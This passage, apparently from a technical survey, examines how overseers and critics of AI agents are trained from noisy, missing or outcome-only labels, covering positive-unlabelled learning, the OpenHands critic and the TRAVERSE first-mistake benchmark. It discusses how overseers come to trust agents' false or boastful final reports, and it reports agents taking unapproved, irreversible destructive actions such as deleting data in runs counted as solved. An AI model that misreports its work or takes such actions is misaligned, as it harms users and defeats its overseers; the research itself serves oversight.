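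Burns and colleagues had seen the same thing in a controlled experiment. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a language model, and gave the teacher only some of the student's features so that the student could reproduce all the teacher's mistakes. The student hardly improved on the teacher. When they instead flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student averaged away the flips but kept the teacher's own errors, recovering to about the teacher's accuracy.

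### Predicting the labeller or predicting the truth

Two different overseers can fit the same training data. One estimates whether the run is correct, and the other estimates what the labeller would say about it. They agree wherever the labeller is right, so a developer who looks only at those runs cannot tell which one they have trained.

This worry comes from theoretical work by Christiano and colleagues on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally when people cannot check the answer. They call a model that predicts the human's answer a "human simulator". Such a model might internally represent a run as failed and still output "correct", because the labeller would have believed the agent's final report.

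The simulator gets a lower loss wherever the two differ, as the fall from 0.41 to 0.16 in the running example illustrates. More data makes this worse. Random errors average out over more runs, but Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data would imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

They also tested an extreme case by adding the teacher's verdict ("I think this is correct" or "incorrect") to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. An extra loss term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident predictions raised the share to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only to 0.05 in this version.

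Pretraining may favour the truth over the labeller's mistakes, because the model may already represent the truth and need only a little training on mostly true labels to bring it out. This works less well if the labeller's mistakes are equally familiar to the model. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason, since future models will probably represent human behaviour clearly, while their students may have had no representation of how a small model errs. An overseer that learns from a model judge similar to itself may be worse off than their students, because it is likely to find the same false reports convincing as the judge does.

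Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide some evidence that familiar errors do harm. They trained a mathematics model using its own earlier mistakes as reference answers, after removing the 16.4% that turned out to be right. The model scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on true answers. When half the references were wrong, a correction that assumes random errors did no better than uncorrected training. They also had people repair 600 database-query tasks, of which 62% contained an annotation error, and found that models trained on the unrepaired versions scored 5 to 12 points lower. These models solved problems and did not judge runs, so the size of the loss may not carry over to overseers.

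### Evidence that would tell the two apart

If the accuracy of the labels is roughly known, agreement with held-out labels can indicate whether an overseer has learned their errors. In the running example, the labels are right for 850 of the 1,000 runs, so an overseer that always predicted the truth would agree with 85% of the labels. The overseer that learned the unstated wording agrees with 95%. An overseer can agree with the labels more often than they are right only if it repeats some of their errors. Burns and colleagues found agreement above label accuracy in all their settings when they used ordinary fine-tuning.

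The reverse does not hold, because an overseer can copy some label errors and still make enough mistakes of its own to lower its agreement with the labels. A stronger test uses only runs where a careful reviewer has found the label to be false. On those runs, the truth-predicting overseer agrees with the reviewer, while the simulator agrees with the label. The runs should come from new tasks, since an overseer may remember the labels of old ones.

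Developers can also edit one feature of a run without changing its correctness. They could replace the error message in a correct fix with another that suits the task equally well, or rewrite a boastful final report in neutral language without changing any action. An overseer that predicts true correctness should hardly change its score. If the score moves in the direction of the label error, the overseer has probably learned that error.

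A large change in score could also come from a bias learned in pretraining, so it helps to repeat the test with a model that was not trained on the labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does this for a collection of scanned documents. Removing the identification codes printed on the test pages made four models that had never trained on the collection 0.3 to 1.8 points more accurate. The same change made every model that had trained on the collection less accurate, because those models had learned to rely on the codes.

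Training an overseer once on unchecked labels and once on checked labels shows how much label errors affect its accuracy. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes this comparison for models that validate mathematical solutions. Part of their training data consists of errors that a model claims to have found in invalid solutions, and some of those claims are false. With each validator set to reject about 5% of valid solutions, checking the claims before training raised the share of invalid solutions caught from 84.8% to 89.6% on one test set, and by 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points on two others. The validators evidently learn from some of the false labels but keep most of their accuracy.

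All these tests except the first need someone to establish the truth for at least some runs, and unlabelled data cannot replace this. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, teachers' labels and resulting students, but the student's squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's in one and 1 higher in the other. Clean labels show which situation holds, and the number needed depends on how many questions the existing labels leave unresolved, not on the size of the student.

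Clean labels would not help if the reviewer who supplied them believed the same false reports as the original labeller. To study errors of that kind, researchers can take runs with a known outcome, falsify the labels of those with a chosen feature, and see whether the overseer copies the pattern. Burns and colleagues did this by flipping the labels of the longest prompts, and their student models learned the false labels much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

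## Training when most outcomes are missing

Methods for handling wrong labels assume that every run has a label, but when people use agents for their own work, most runs never get one. In Wang and colleagues' records, fewer than one in ten segments have an outcome label. A developer can drop the unlabelled runs or count them as failures, but whether either choice is safe depends on why the labels are missing.

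### Why a label may be missing

Labels are missing at random if every run has the same chance of getting one. Suppose a company picks 100 of its 1,000 runs at random and pays reviewers to check them. Dropping the other 900 leaves less data but introduces no bias.

Labels can also be missing for a reason visible in the data. If reviewers check mostly short runs, the success rate among labelled runs may be far from the overall rate. But among runs of any given length, the labelled runs are still a fair sample. An overseer that reads the whole run can therefore learn the right scores, although it will have few labelled long runs to learn from.

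Missing labels are hardest to handle when a run's chance of getting a label depends on whether it is correct. Suppose users try the agent's code, then open a pull request for 60% of the correct runs and 20% of the wrong ones, and only runs with a pull request get a label. In the running example, with 500 correct runs out of 1,000, this gives labels to 300 correct runs and 100 wrong ones. Even if all 400 labels are right, an overseer trained on them gives a score of 0.75 to a run that has an even chance of being correct. The ranking of the runs doesn't change, because selection here depends only on correctness, but the scores are too high, and the 400 labelled runs alone can't be used to detect this.

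Statisticians call these cases "missing completely at random", "missing at random" and "missing not at random". The second term is confusing because it covers reviewers who prefer short runs, even though run length then affects which outcomes are missing.

Real records mix all three. In the data from Wang and colleagues, a segment gets a survival label only if the agent committed its changes, the commit's identifier appears in the tool output, and that identifier matches a pull request. Much of this is visible in the trajectory. But a user who dislikes the result may discard it before anyone commits it, and then the label is missing because the work was bad.

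Restricting the data to reviewed work also shifts the success rate. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents and excluded 1,249 that had no human comments. By their counts, maintainers merged 63% of the remaining requests and 48% of the excluded ones.

### Runs that reach the step limit

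Developers usually stop an agent when it reaches a fixed step limit and record the run as a failure. That label is accurate for that limit but less suitable if the overseer will later judge runs with a higher one. Suppose 100 runs reach the limit, and 40 of them would have succeeded with the higher limit. All 100 of those outcomes are missing, and counting them as failures creates 40 false negatives, all on long runs.

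Some agents also finish the work but don't stop. In AgentRewardBench, experts labelled 44 of the 707 runs that hit the step limit as successes, so automatically labelling these runs as failures would have been wrong for 6% of them. Dropping all 707 would be worse for calibration, because it would raise the success rate in the data from 27% to 52%. Checking the final state of every run, whether or not the agent ended it, is safer.

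### What a merge or rejection records

Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests to find out why maintainers had closed them. Only 35.7% showed clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale. The remaining 33.1% showed no reason. Even if every unexplained rejection was due to a technical fault, about three in ten rejections would still have been for workflow reasons.

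Counting a merge as a success can also give an agent too much credit. In 15.4% of 364 merged requests, reviewers had first asked for revisions or added their own commits. This happened in 29 of 49 merged requests from GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex, so a merge label doesn't mean quite the same thing for both agents.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers merged about a third of the changes when the agent had a poor record in the repository, and 70% when it had a good one. The merge rate also ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the repository had merged other agent changes.

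The researchers then ran some of the code. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. Of 23 rejected changes, 6 delivered the promised improvement. The comparison is rough because the two groups were chosen and tested differently, but a merge does seem to be some evidence that a change works.

An overseer could learn to reproduce part of the error in merge labels. File names often identify the repository, so the overseer can lower its loss by learning which repositories merge most pull requests. Like learning which tasks are easy, this would raise its AUC but would not help it choose between runs on the same issue.

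### Counting unconfirmed runs as failures

Sometimes the only labels are confirmed successes. For example, a user may thank the agent when its work is right and otherwise say nothing. *Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a model on confirmed successes and unlabelled runs, which may be correct or wrong. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares such data to medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have.

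Suppose users confirm 125 of the 500 correct runs in the running example, at random, and the developer counts the other 875 runs as failures. Of these supposed failures, 375 are correct. The labelling rate, c, is the share of correct runs that users confirm, here 125/500 = 0.25. A run with a chance p of being correct then has this chance of a confirmation:

P(confirmed) = cp.

Cross-entropy training teaches the overseer to output this value. A run with an 80% chance of being correct gets 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and a run that is certain to be correct gets only 0.25. A developer who accepts only runs scoring above 0.5 would therefore reject every run.

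Dividing each score by c corrects it, as Elkan and Noto (2008) showed in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. This requires that every correct run has the same chance c of being confirmed and that nobody confirms a wrong run. It is equivalent to random label errors with a = 0, b = 0.75 and J = 0.25. The uncorrected scores already rank the runs correctly, so an overseer used only for best-of-N selection needs no correction.

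If c is unknown, a developer can estimate it by averaging the overseer's scores on confirmed runs kept out of training. In an artificial example, Elkan and Noto estimated c as 0.193 from 20 confirmed cases, when the true value was 0.2. The estimate is exact only if confirmed runs could not be mistaken for failures. If c is 0.25 and every correct run looks only 80% likely to be correct, the average score on confirmed runs is 0.20. Dividing a correct run's score by 0.20 instead of 0.25 then raises its estimated chance of being correct from 80% to 100%.

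Without further assumptions, the confirmations cannot determine c, the share of successes that are confirmed. If 125 of 1,000 runs are confirmed, the success rate could be 50% with a quarter of successes confirmed, or 25% with half of them confirmed. Reviewing a random sample of runs gives an estimate of the success rate, which can then be used to calculate c. If half the sample is correct, c is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25.

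Elkan and Noto also give a way to train directly on corrected labels. If an unconfirmed run has the uncorrected score g, its chance of being correct is

((1 − c)/c) × (g/(1 − g)).

For the run with g = 0.20, this is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The run enters the training data twice, as a success with weight 0.75 and as a failure with weight 0.25. Its chance of having succeeded is slightly below the original 80% because the lack of a confirmation is weak evidence of failure.

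### Training with a known success rate

Another method corrects the loss instead of the scores. It needs the success rate π, which a developer can estimate from a small random review. With true labels, the average loss would be

π × (average loss(correct) on correct runs) + (1 − π) × (average loss(wrong) on wrong runs).

Confirmed runs can stand in for correct runs in the left-hand term. The other term is harder to estimate because there is no sample of known failures. But the pool of all 1,000 runs, with the confirmations ignored, mixes correct and wrong runs. If the program treats every run in the pool as a failure, the average loss is the term it needs plus a contribution from the correct runs. The program can estimate that contribution from the confirmed runs and subtract it.

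Let C₁ be the average of loss(correct) on confirmed runs, C₀ the average of loss(wrong) on the same runs, and U₀ the average of loss(wrong) on the whole pool. The estimated loss is

πC₁ + (U₀ − πC₀).

Suppose an overseer scores every correct run at 0.8 and every wrong run at 0.2. Then C₀ = −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and U₀ = 0.92. The bracket is 0.92 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.11, which is what the wrong runs would have contributed with true labels.

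A large network can make this formula's estimate misleadingly low by memorising the confirmed runs. If it scores those 125 runs at 0.99 and the other 875 at 0.01, C₀ rises to 4.61, U₀ is only 0.58, and the bracket falls to −1.72, although a real average loss cannot be negative. The overseer gets this low estimate while rejecting 375 correct runs, and pushing the confirmed runs' scores closer to 1 lowers the estimate further.

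Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, stop the bracket from counting as less than zero:

πC₁ + max(0, U₀ − πC₀).

During training, the program computes the bracket on each small batch of examples. When it falls below zero, the program takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorisation. The researchers tested this by training networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 confirmed even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The test loss went up again as training continued with the uncorrected formula, but with the non-negative version it ended lower than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with true labels.

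### Learned rewards for robots

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied this loss to robots that learn from demonstrations. In the usual method, a model learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for resembling the expert. This method treats everything the agent does as a failure, but as the agent improves, some of its attempts succeed. The model can then tell those attempts from the expert's only by irrelevant details such as the lighting.

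The researchers instead treated the agent's attempts as unlabelled. In a simulated task where a robot arm lifts an object, the usual model gradually stopped recognising expert demonstrations it had not trained on, while the positive-unlabelled model kept recognising them. Its agent came close to the expert's performance. On a harder task, stacking cubes, its agent did much better than the usual method but worse than the expert.

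The method's results depended on the assumed success rate. At 0.5, the model classified both successes and failures correctly. At low values it classified everything as a failure, and at high values everything as a success. The right value rises as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed during training.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, used stored attempts instead of new ones. They had 8,000 attempts for each of four robot-arm tasks, and about a quarter succeeded. They marked each success as a demonstration with probability 1/16 and left all other attempts unlabelled. The table shows the average return on two of the tasks, where an attempt earns one point for each of its 400 steps in which the task is solved.

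| Treatment of unlabelled attempts | Sliding task | Stacking task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward of 0 | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model that learns them as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model with positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards, for comparison | 312 | 300 |

These results are encouraging, but Żołna and colleagues chose the demonstrations at random from the successes, which guaranteed that the method's main assumption held. Users and maintainers do not choose at random what to confirm, so the assumption may not hold for their labels.

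### When easy successes are confirmed more often

Suppose that half of the 500 correct runs are short and half are long, and that reviewers confirm 40% of the short ones but only 10% of the long ones, which take more effort to check. They still confirm 125 runs and the overall labelling rate is still 0.25, but the scores change:

| Run | True chance of being correct | Learned score | Score divided by 0.25 |
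|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Long | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Short | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

A short run that is probably wrong now outranks a long run that is probably correct, and dividing every score by the same number cannot change the order. This misranking harms best-of-N selection because attempts at the same task differ in length. If the confirmation rate depended only on the task, for example because some projects have more active reviewers, the order within each task would stay the same.

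Bekker and Davis show that the scores still rank runs in the right order if the confirmation rate rises with the chance of being correct. If reviewers confirmed 40% of the successes among runs with p = 0.8 and 10% among runs with p = 0.3, the scores would be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. These scores exaggerate the gap but keep the better run ahead.

If the confirmation rates are known, weighting the runs can correct the bias. The method in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) counts a confirmed run with a confirmation rate of 0.4 as 1/0.4 = 2.5 successes and also as a failure with a weight of −1.5. The negative weight cancels the 1.5 similar correct runs that the program counts as failures because nobody confirmed them. For a long run with a confirmation rate of 0.1, the weights are 10 and −9, so a few confirmations can have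 a large effect on training.

The rate at which correct runs are confirmed is rarely known. If every run may have its own rate, a missing confirmation can always mean either that the run was wrong or that it was correct but unlikely to be confirmed. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the rate depends on fewer features than correctness does. If it depends only on length, for example, correct runs of similar length are about equally likely to be confirmed.

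*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines 510 agent runs that safety monitors had flagged as unsafe, 239 of which were in fact safe. The task was to rank the flagged runs so that reviewers would see the false alarms first. For each combination of monitor and dataset, the training data contained 40 runs known to be safe. The test was hard because the monitor had accepted all 40, whereas the safe runs to be found were ones it had flagged.

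The non-negative method reached an average AUC of 0.552, the same as the monitors' own scores. About 13 of the 27 alarms it ranked highest were false, roughly what random choice would give. Yan and colleagues designed a method for this mismatch that shifts the confirmed examples towards the flagged runs and penalises the overseer less for giving a high score to an alarm that may be false. It reached an average AUC of 0.617, and about 23 of its top 27 alarms were false.

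### The OpenHands critic

Wang and colleagues gave every segment labels that don't require an outcome, rather than counting the unlabelled segments as failures. They defined 24 behavioural features. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as a request to undo the change, and two describe infrastructure faults. OpenAI's o3 labelled the features from the trajectory and the user's next message, if there was one, without seeing whether the code survived.

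They then trained a critic with 4 billion parameters to predict the features and the outcome together. The critic learned to predict the features from all 150,290 training segments, but only 4,266 had a survival label and 8,203 a merge label. Where the outcome was missing, it learned only from the features. The training data also included 4,238 SWE-Gym runs. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3, which makes it practical to use during a live session.

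The table gives each critic's AUC on the real-use outcome it learned to predict, and its best-of-eight result on SWE-bench Verified. The best-of-eight test covers the 148 tasks where some of the eight runs succeeded and others failed.

| Training | AUC in real use | Best-of-eight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
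| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Adding the features improved selection for both outcomes, by 15 points for merging and 10 for survival. Across all tasks, including those where selection makes no difference, the best critic beat random choice by 4.6 points.

In real use the features helped less consistently. They raised the survival critic's AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 but lowered the merge critic's from 0.64 to 0.58. OpenHands uses the scores with features to argue that survival is the better training signal, but without the features the two critics score almost the same. The scores are also not directly comparable because each critic is tested on a different outcome.

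The critic's AUC depends on how survival is turned into a label. It was 0.69 when a segment counted as a success only if all its code survived, 0.54 when half the code was enough, and 0.51 when the critic predicted the surviving share directly. All these figures come from segments that had an outcome label, so they don't measure how well the critic judges work that never reached a pull request.

The features may help selection more because they track success better on benchmarks than in real use. On both SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, runs that o3 marked as incomplete passed the tests 21 percentage points less often than other runs. In real use, those marked as incomplete succeeded one point more often. Segments with risky actions that the user had not approved even succeeded 5 points more often in real use, and segments with repeated failed actions succeeded 6 points more often. Perhaps longer and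 more ambitious sessions contain more of these apparent faults and also produce more code that people keep. Whatever the reason, a critic trained on such outcomes could learn to score unapproved risky actions favourably.

The features may also be wrong. The critic reproduced o3's labels with an average AUC of 0.78, but this measures agreement with o3, and the paper reports no human check of those labels.

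### Transfer between agent models

The eight candidates for each task were four runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues also tested selection among the four runs of each model separately. The table shows the change in percentage points from random choice.

| Training | Sonnet runs | Opus runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 |
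| Survival and features | +3.9 | +2.6 |
| Survival (half is enough) and features | +1.8 | −1.2 |

Without the features, the critic seems to have learned signs of success that hold for Sonnet but mislead it on Opus. The best version with features helped on both models, though another version with the same features was slightly worse than random on Opus.

The gains within one model are much smaller than in the mixed pool, where the best critic already had a 14.8-point advantage when choosing among four candidates. Part of that advantage may come from recognising which model produced each run and preferring runs from stronger models. This helps when the candidates come from several models, but it would not help a developer who samples eight runs from the same agent.

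### Choosing training data by survival or by score

Observed outcomes were also better than the critic's scores for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model separately on three sets of 3,673 segments each. The model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on segments whose code had survived in full, 47.8% when trained on segments the critic selected, and 46.2% when trained on random segments. Before fine-tuning, it solved 46.6%.

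The survival set may also have benefited from how its segments were selected. Each one contained a commit traceable to a pull request, which favoured sessions with finished, usable changes. Comparing the set with random segments that also had traceable commits would show how much of the gain came from survival itself.

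## Turning one outcome into labels for every step

Even when a run has an outcome label, its 30 or 100 steps usually have none. People rarely have time to label them, so developers derive step labels from the outcome. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption about how steps relate to outcomes, and that assumption is often false for agent runs.

### How often outcomes and steps disagree

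In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues released TRAVERSE, a benchmark drawn from 2,518 runs on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. They agreed well on whether there was one (κ = 0.77) and on which step it was (κ = 0.73), and a third person settled most of their disagreements. On the bioinformatics runs, the annotators also saw a model's suggestions, which may have raised their agreement.

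The published figures imply these counts:

| | First mistake found | No single mistake found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 808 | 1,151 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 | 1,367 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,396 | 2,518 |

The 343 runs are the 30.5% in which the agent made a mistake and still solved the task. In the 588 runs, the agent failed without any one decisive error. If a developer used the outcome to guess whether a run contained a mistake, they would label 31% of the runs with a mistake as clean and 42% of the clean runs as flawed, giving a J of only 0.27.

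In software runs, the extreme case, annotators found a mistake in 44% of the solved runs and 50% of the failed ones, so the outcome is almost no guide to whether the agent made a mistake. Software agents solved the task after 72% of their first mistakes, compared with 19% for terminal agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, since a failing test or an error message can help an agent recover. Within each domain, agents recovered about as often whether or not their reasoning acknowledged the mistake.

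Outcome labels also miss harm. A safety audit by a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions, most of which overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. Three quarters of the 65 were irreversible. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models did the audit. Step labels missed much of the harm too, with 54% of the unsafe actions in steps labelled correct. The study counts a step as an error only if it leads away from solving the task, and deleting an unrelated directory may not do that.

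### Finding the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models, all since superseded, to find the first mistake in agent runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding it in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%. The models often came close. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time and a step within three of it 48.7% of the time. On the bioinformatics runs, which average only ten steps, it named the exact step 63.2% of the time.

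Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but GPT-5.5 tended to flag too many runs and Claude Opus 4.6 too few. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed ones, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were clean. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the flawed runs.

The team then trained a verifier called Scout, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 software and terminal runs with a label on every step. The labels had no explanations, so the team showed them to Gemini 3 Flash and had it write an analysis of each run, retrying until its verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded analyses whose verdicts matched the labels.

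The reward needed some care because only 9% of the steps were wrong. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout accepts and R_i the share of wrong steps that it catches. An average of the two would give 0.5 to a model that accepts everything. The team multiplied them instead, which gives such a model 0. But the product stays at 0 until Scout catches at least one mistake, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal rewards. They therefore added a term for judging the run as a whole:

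reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0).

For runs without a mistake, the product gives way to a simpler rule, 1 if Scout accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

On held-out runs, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the frontier models. Rahman and colleagues report that it could also locate mistakes in bioinformatics runs, a domain that was not in its training data. The team then used Scout for best-of-N selection. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the runs Scout chose succeeded on 90.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3% for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for a single run by the best agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was 78.0% for Scout and 77.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, a difference of only three tasks in 500.

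These selections used Scout's probability that the whole run was correct, and the other selectors were general models. The results therefore don't show how much the step labels contributed. Comparing Scout with the same model trained only on the outcomes of the same runs would measure that.

### One run labelled in four ways

Scout needed a label on every step, which few developers can afford. There are four common ways to make do with less. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 12 of a 30-step run, repairs it at step 20 and passes the tests. The methods would label three of its steps as follows:

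| Method | Step 5 (sound) | Step 12 (mistake) | Step 20 (repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting the outcome | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Labelling up to the first mistake | correct | wrong | no label |
| Sampling eight continuations | correct | probably correct | correct |
| Treating the run as a bag | correct | correct | correct |

Only labelling up to the first mistake identifies the error, but unlike the other methods, it requires someone to find that error.

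### Discounting the outcome

For its 2025 critic, All Hands AI labeled the last step of each run 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they failed, then gave every earlier step 0.99 times the label of the step after it. The first step of a successful run therefore gets 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.75 if the run has 30 steps and 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 if it has 100. Every step of a failed run gets 0.

Read as a judgement of soundness, the zeros are mostly wrong. In TRAVERSE, software runs with a mistake had 2.8 wrong steps on average and terminal runs had 7.5, while flawed runs in the two domains averaged about 28 and 35 steps. A zero on every step would mislabel about nine in ten steps of such a software run and nearly eight in ten of such a terminal run. (How much weight failed runs should get in training is a separate question.)

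The labels make more sense as forecasts. Over many runs that pass through similar points, the average label rises with the chance of success but falls with the number of steps remaining. An agent certain to succeed in 99 more steps gets 0.37, and so does one with a 50% chance of succeeding in 30 more steps (0.5 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.37). An overseer trained on these values could abandon a long run that is likely to succeed in favour of a shorter one that is less likely to.

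This problem disappears when developers compare finished runs by the score at the last step, where the label is the outcome itself. All Hands AI used its critic to choose among finished solutions, and its agent's result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. This is good evidence that the critic can judge whole runs, but it does not test the critic's scores for earlier steps.

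### Labelling up to the first mistake

An annotator who finds the first mistake can label every step before it "correct", label the mistake "wrong" and leave the rest blank. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give the usual training objective for such labels. If the first mistake is at step j and the overseer gives step t a probability q_t of being correct, training maximises

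log q₁ + … + log q_{j−1} + log(1 − q_j).

Suppose the first mistake is at step 14, and the overseer gives each of the 13 earlier steps a 0.95 probability of being correct and step 14 a probability of 0.4. It then assigns a probability of 0.95¹³ × 0.6 = 0.31 to step 14 being the first mistake. The formula leaves out later steps because it is unclear what "correct" would mean for them. If an agent misdiagnoses a bug and then carefully edits the wrong file, the edit is sound given the diagnosis but useless for the task.

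Leaving these steps out avoids doubtful labels but discards most of the errors. In TRAVERSE, a software agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. For terminal agents, the figures were 5% and 58%. Only 1,088 of the 6,994 wrong steps in the software and terminal runs (16%) were first mistakes, so this method would have discarded the rest. It also leaves out every repair. A monitor watching a running agent has to score the steps after a mistake, but an overseer trained this way would have no labels for those steps in its training data.

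Annotators can also mark the wrong step. If the mark is three steps too late, the real mistake and the two steps after it are labeled "correct", and one of its consequences is labeled "wrong". Human annotators sometimes do this, and the frontier models' results suggest that a model judge would do it often. In runs like the 588 that failed without a decisive mistake, every step would enter the training data as correct, although the agent never got the work done.

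Gadetsky and colleagues also tried to find mistakes in solutions to mathematics problems without using annotators. They place a plus sign after each step before a candidate first mistake and a minus sign after the candidate, then add up the log probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to these signs. Each prompt contains several solutions, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. A verifier trained to maximise this score was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first mistakes than the same model scoring one solution at a time.

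But the score could also become very high when every solution in the prompt had its mistake at the same position, regardless of content, and the team had to correct for this. Without outside labels, the training signal comes only from the pretrained model's own judgments, so the verifier will probably accept a mistake that the pretrained model accepts.

### Sampling continuations

A developer can also test a step by letting a model continue from it several times. Xia and colleagues did this for agents and averaged the results. In mathematics, researchers often use a yes-or-no label instead, counting a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule with eight continuations per step.

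The rule assumes that continuations from sound steps sometimes succeed and continuations from faulty steps never do. If only 5% of continuations from a sound step on a hard problem succeed, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, and the step gets a false negative label. If 10% of continuations from a faulty step on an easy problem recover, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, and the step gets a false positive label.

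Using more continuations makes the sound step less likely to look wrong, but makes the faulty step more likely to look correct. With 32 continuations, the sound step looks wrong 19% of the time and the faulty step looks correct 97% of the time. No number of continuations can rank the sound step above the faulty one, because the sound step has a lower chance of success.

Ding and colleagues found both errors when they compared these labels with human annotations of 3,400 solutions. Labels that placed the first mistake too early came mostly from problems the sampling model could rarely solve. Other labels placed it too late because the model had repaired the mistake in some continuations. With a stronger model, these late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

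Their method, SCAN, makes three changes. It uses only problems that the sampling model solves often enough. For steps near the first apparent mistake, starting two steps before it, SCAN replaces the yes-or-no label with the share of successful continuations. It also divides that share by the model's overall success rate on the problem and caps the result at 1. If the model solves the hard problem 5% of the time, the sound step gets 0.05/0.05 = 1. If it solves the easy problem 80% of the time, the faulty step gets 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. The division correctly ranks the sound step above the faulty one, although SCAN would probably have excluded the hard problem anyway because the model solves it so rarely. Excluding such problems leaves few hard ones in the overseer's training data, and those may be where the overseer is needed most.

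Ding and colleagues tested SCAN on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-annotated mathematics solutions. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the first mistake in flawed solutions and one for recognising flawless ones. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.1 with SCAN. A similar model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older collection of continuation labels, scored 28.9, and one trained on human labels scored 56.5.

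The size of this gain is uncertain, because the SCAN model also learned from different solutions labelled by different models. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang et al., 2026) applied SCAN's procedure to the Math-Shepherd solutions with another sampling model. The resulting model scored 29.1, barely more than the 27.8 the paper measured for the unrepaired labels. How well the repair works may therefore depend heavily on the sampling model.

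Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a larger sampling model is not enough to solve the problem. Across seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the eight-continuation rule agreed with human step labels only 61% to 67% of the time, and the largest model did not have the highest agreement. Their first fix, aimed at false positives, uses a language model to read each successful continuation and counts it as a failure if a later step explicitly corrects the step being tested. With one sampling model, this raised the labels' accuracy from 61% to 71%.

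In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. An overseer trained on the original labels scored this step 89 out of 100. After the first repair, the score fell to 43.

The second repair uses the overseer's own scores to revise its training labels. After each round of training, the overseer's score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a threshold, and training starts again. The threshold shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first repair and 57.4 after the second. This works if the overseer has not yet learned the errors in the labels. If the false labels follow a pattern that it has learned, its scores agree with them and the revision leaves them in place.

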